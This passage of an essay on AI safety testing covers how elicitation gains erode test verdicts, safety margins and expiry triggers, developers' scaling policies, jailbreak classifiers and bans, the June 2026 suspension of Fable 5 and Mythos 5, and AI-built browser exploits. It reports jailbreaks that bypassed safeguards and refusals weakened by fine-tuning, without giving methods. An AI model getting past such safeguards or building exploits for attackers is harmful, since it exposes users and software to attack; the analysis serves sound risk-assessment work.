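The comparison may not hold for long after release. Anyone can invent a better scaffold or training method, and a developer probably can't assemble a red team that stands in for the whole machine-learning research community. The essay proposes treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed periods. For each period, the developer tests the model under conditions at least as favourable to attackers as the current ones, then tests it again when methods have advanced. The red team can read the same published papers as the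 terrorists, so it doesn't have to invent every new method itself.

This works less well against states and criminal groups that keep their best methods secret. It also requires the model to stay on the developer's own servers, so that the developer can act on any new danger it discovers.

A developer can check whether its red team is better than outsiders at finding *jailbreaks*, or ways around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a plan to build an internal team that finds more jailbreaks than all the participants in the company's public reward programmes combined. If outsiders keep finding jailbreaks that the internal team missed, the team's failure to find one is weak evidence that a model is safe.

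### How large a margin, and how long it lasts

Attackers may improve between tests, so METR proposed in 2024 that developers add a safety margin. The margin should cover improvements that the developer makes before the next test and those that outsiders make, particularly if somebody steals the model's parameters.

METR's extra work on GPT-4 added eight points, but the true gain could have been about sixteen. A cautious margin on those tasks would therefore be about sixteen points, more than half the improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. The right margin also depends on how thorough the original test was. When AISI raised the token budget for its hacking tasks, the best models' estimated time horizon rose from 2 hours to 14. A developer who had tested only with the smaller budget would have needed a sevenfold margin to allow for attackers who used more tokens, even without any new techniques.

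Developers can turn a margin measured in attackers' effort into an expiry date. Suppose the strongest real attempt so far cost $10,000, testers have failed with a $1 million attempt, and only the strongest attempt matters. The margin M is then 100. If the strongest attempt grows by a factor g each year, the margin lasts log M / log g years. With tenfold annual growth, as in the worked forecast, it lasts two years. If re-testing and repairs take three months, the developer should start by month 21. A free scaffold that made each dollar ten times as effective would immediately shorten the remaining time by a year.

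If attackers' efforts add up instead, small attempts stay dangerous and there is no such margin. The developer can choose a maximum acceptable risk and let the verdict expire when expected further effort would push the risk above it. With the original prior from the worked forecast and one unit of effort without an incident, the chance of an incident reaches 5% after about another half unit of effort. That would take attackers about six months at the first year's rate, but seven weeks at four times that rate.

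An expiry date is not enough by itself, because a big improvement may come the week after a test. The verdict should also lapse early if something happens that the testers did not allow for. Useful triggers include:

- a published scaffold or training method that beats the tested one by a set amount on the same tasks
- a real attempt that uses more than a set share of the effort in the largest test
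- a jailbreak that works for many kinds of harmful request
- a large fall in the cost of running the model.

None of this is possible if the original test recorded only a pass. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues advised the US standards agency NIST to recommend that developers assess how close a model is to breaching a threshold.

Security certificates are a useful example of how narrowly to word a verdict on an AI model. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying products such as firewalls, evaluators look for weaknesses that an attacker of a stated strength could exploit. Patel (2026) explains in *SoK* that a certificate covers one version of a product, in one configuration, at one point in time. If the owner changes the settings, the certificate no longer applies. An equivalent verdict would name the model's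 version, scaffold, token budget and safeguards, and the kind of attacker the testers assumed.

Even such careful wording doesn't make the product secure. Researchers have found critical flaws in products certified at high levels, and some defeated a certified card-payment terminal with a small hole and a paperclip. Certification can also cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and take years, which is far too slow for a model whose attackers may get new tools every few months.

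Patel points out that a correct failure is harder to document than a success, because the record may show that a device rejected a connection without showing why. Similarly, if AI testers record only that a model failed, later teams can't tell whether it lacked the ability, ran out of tokens or had a poor scaffold. With the full transcripts, those teams can start with the attempts that came closest.

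### What developers have promised

Anthropic's changes to its policy show how hard it is to set a timetable for re-testing. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the company promised in the original 2023 version to run new tests every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools, and whenever training computation, adjusted for better algorithms, grew fourfold. In October 2024 it extended the three-month interval to six months because the shorter deadline had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

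Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the six-month rule and applied it to both new and existing models. The company counted calendar months because it had no way to measure how much elicitation had improved. Its testers also had to forecast informally how far improved elicitation would raise the results before the next round of testing. They had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous level unless widely accessible enhancements made surprising progress.

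The 2024 revision also dropped a sixfold buffer between current models and the danger thresholds, with Anthropic arguing that the science couldn't support a precise figure. If the buffer measured training computation, it would have covered some of the enhancements in Davidson and colleagues' review, but not those with gains of more than twentyfold. So Anthropic had a point about precision, although an imprecise buffer may still be better than none. An Anthropic employee, replying to criticism in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, admitted that earlier testing had missed significant abilities, but added that the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have taken them across. A large distance from the thresholds can make up for weak testing, but that distance shrinks as models improve.

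The present policy, Version 3.4, took effect in July 2026. Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models. This should give old models a regular review, but the timing rules no longer mention accumulated gains in elicitation. The company must publish an extra analysis when it deploys a significantly more capable model, or finds that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A better scaffold for an old model does not trigger this extra analysis. Each report must describe the tests and safeguards for every model it covers, but the policy does not explicitly require testers to repeat old tests with new tools.

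In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the British research centre GovAI welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. Outside review is mandatory only in limited cases, such as a heavily redacted report on a model that has passed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

Other companies had generally promised less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's earlier policy came first with 34%, Cohere's came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A policy combining the best practices found across the group would have scored 54%. The scores measure written commitments rather than what companies do, so a careful company with a vague policy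 could score badly.

Vague wording is a particular problem when estimates go out of date. Stelling and colleagues point out that better scaffolds can make new safeguards necessary even if the model hasn't changed, and they want thresholds to include safety margins. But most of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development. An outsider who learns of a powerful new scaffold can't predict from such a policy whether the company will re-test its models.

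Some of these promises now have legal consequences. In California, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own policy, though it isn't clear what counts as a violation. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria for managing risk. Since August 2026, as Riegler and colleagues explain, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their availability. It could test an old model with new tools without waiting for the developer.

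### Repairing safeguards and banning users

A developer that hosts its own model can add defences without changing the model. Anthropic paired Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block harmful requests about hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set them to block many harmless requests as well, so an attacker who gets slightly past what they block will usually reach something harmless. The company also stores customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks, and it accepts reports of jailbreaks from outside researchers.

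Blocking requests and banning accounts work better together than separately. Suppose a classifier stops each jailbreak attempt 99% of the time, independently of the others. An attacker who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the developer closes each account after ten attempts, the chance per account is about 10%, and the attacker needs new accounts to keep trying.

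A banned attacker still has the same motive and can move to another company's model or an open-weight one. A repair also covers only the jailbreaks already found, and it may not last. Anthropic intends to keep adjusting its classifiers to interrupt fewer legitimate users. If it loosens them too far, the model's clean record under stricter classifiers will no longer be a good guide to its risk.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

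In June 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were taken out of service because of a single new elicitation result. The two shared an underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Before Fable 5's release, the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly.

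On 12 June, three days after the release, the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

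Anthropic disputed the importance of this finding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), arguing that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, almost no developer could release a new model. It later reported that three other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

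If Anthropic's comparison is right, many weaker models would have produced the same result, so the finding was almost no evidence that Fable 5 gave attackers a new ability. It was better evidence about the safeguards, since it showed that thousands of hours of testing had missed a way past them. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave access only to routine defensive work, which the classifiers had been blocking as a precaution.

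The government's reasoning is harder to judge because its letter, according to Anthropic, gave no details. An official who learns of one jailbreak doesn't know how many more will follow. A hosted model can also be turned back on, which is some reason to suspend it before anyone has finished the comparison. But the suspension also harmed security, because the defenders who used Mythos 5 lost access to it for two weeks.

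The government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases, although it interrupted ordinary programming more often. The company says that government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the controls ended after Anthropic added safeguards. It is unclear whether officials changed their minds because of the repair or because they had decided the original finding was minor. The second explanation is plausible if the old safeguards were already that strong.

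To avoid another such dispute, Anthropic and its partners have begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale is based on how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily somebody can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Riegler and colleagues note that a finding scores zero if a public tool can produce an equivalent result with similar time and help. This is the right comparison for judging whether one model adds to the danger, but as public tools improve, the same jailbreak would score lower even while the total danger to the public rises.

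### A head start for defenders

A developer can also delay general release and let defenders use the model first. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, when it announced *Project Glasswing*, which gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. AISI had found that the model completed The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network, in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it.

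Defenders with early access to a model can use it to find and fix flaws. Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws found with an early version of the model, according to Bobby Holley, the browser's chief technology officer (quoted in Willison, 2026). Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and the much better methods that its engineers developed for using them. Defenders, like attackers, can get more out of an unchanged model by improving their scaffolds.

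Fixing flaws makes an attack more expensive. Before these models existed, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, browser makers didn't expect to remove every exploitable flaw, so they tried to make attacks so expensive that only groups with almost unlimited budgets could afford them. Firefox therefore runs each website in a *sandbox*, a separate process with limited access to the computer, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to take over the page and another to escape. In the threshold model, each added layer raises the effort a successful attempt requires.

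For many other organisations, finding flaws has been easier than fixing them. According to *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched*, about fifty Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by late May, and repairs were not keeping up. Finding a flaw early does little to protect users until somebody fixes it.

### When a published fix helps attackers

A fix protects only the people who install it. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that companies often have to test an update first, and many updates require them to shut systems down temporarily. Most attacks already use known flaws that the victim hasn't fixed. Once a fix is public, attackers can study it to find the flaw, which can reduce the effort needed to attack anyone who hasn't updated.

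AI makes this work much faster. Mythos Preview built working attacks from eight of the 18 recent Firefox fixes that Anthropic gave it. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, without the source code. Axios reports that the longest took about 5.7 hours. Real attackers have also been quick. Digital Today describes attacks that began 20 hours after the disclosure of a flaw in one programming tool, and less than 10 hours after the disclosure of a flaw in another.

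With Firefox, attackers could start even before users had an update to install, because Mozilla's code is public and anyone can see a fix before Mozilla releases it. Epoch AI used this gap in its October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that built attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) adds that each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours to develop and could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious web page.

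For each attack, the model had to use published fixes and also discover an unpublished flaw that let it out of the sandbox. It found the flaw every time. Epoch AI told Mozilla about the flaw, and Firefox 159.0 closed it on 27 October, removing a step that all six attacks had needed. The same approach failed against Chrome, even after the researchers had spent about $100,000.

Fixing 271 flaws in April did not make Firefox safe from a cheap open-weight model six months later. The fixes may still have made the attacks harder, but nobody ran the same test on a version without them, so their effect is unknown. Epoch AI advises developers to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and to publish fixes at different times if an attacker could combine the flaws.

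### Models that nobody can withdraw

The head start from restricting a closed model ends when an open-weight model catches up. GLM-5.3 came out in August, four months after Project Glasswing began. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on part of Chrome in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers also weakened the model's refusals while leaving it able to do most of its normal work. Anthropic sells competing models, so it has a commercial reason to stress this danger. The programmer and blogger jyn mentions that motive but agrees with the warning, and thinks the hard part for defenders will be getting fixes installed.

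Z.ai, the Chinese company that made GLM-5.3, released the model's parameters only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The evaluation gave the company a last chance to change the model or keep it closed. Once the parameters were public, neither the company nor a government order like the one in June could withdraw the copies others had downloaded.

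A developer of an open-weight model therefore needs a much larger safety margin. Suppose again that only the strongest attempt matters, that the strongest so far cost $10,000, and that this figure grows tenfold a year. For a hosted model that the developer re-tests every six months and can repair at once, a margin of about 3.2 times is enough, so testers have to fail with an attempt costing about $32,000. For an open-weight model that people will go on using for three years, the margin has to be a thousandfold, so testers have to fail with a $10 million attempt before release.

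That may be more than most developers can spend, and a model with dangerous abilities would fail the test anyway. Anthropic's 2025 policy acknowledged that if a developer releases a model's parameters, its safeguards might be unable to pass the policy's red-team tests, because fine-tuning removes safeguards so easily. The developer can then either release only models that fall well short of dangerous abilities or accept a risk that depends on how well other people protect the targets.

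Re-testing an open-weight model after release is still worthwhile, even though the developer can't recall it. Software makers can learn which attacks have become easy, and the developer can learn whether its next model needs a larger safety margin. Defenders can respond to a warning about hacking by fixing the most exposed systems first. A warning about biological weapons would be harder to act on, because protecting people against a disease is harder than updating software.
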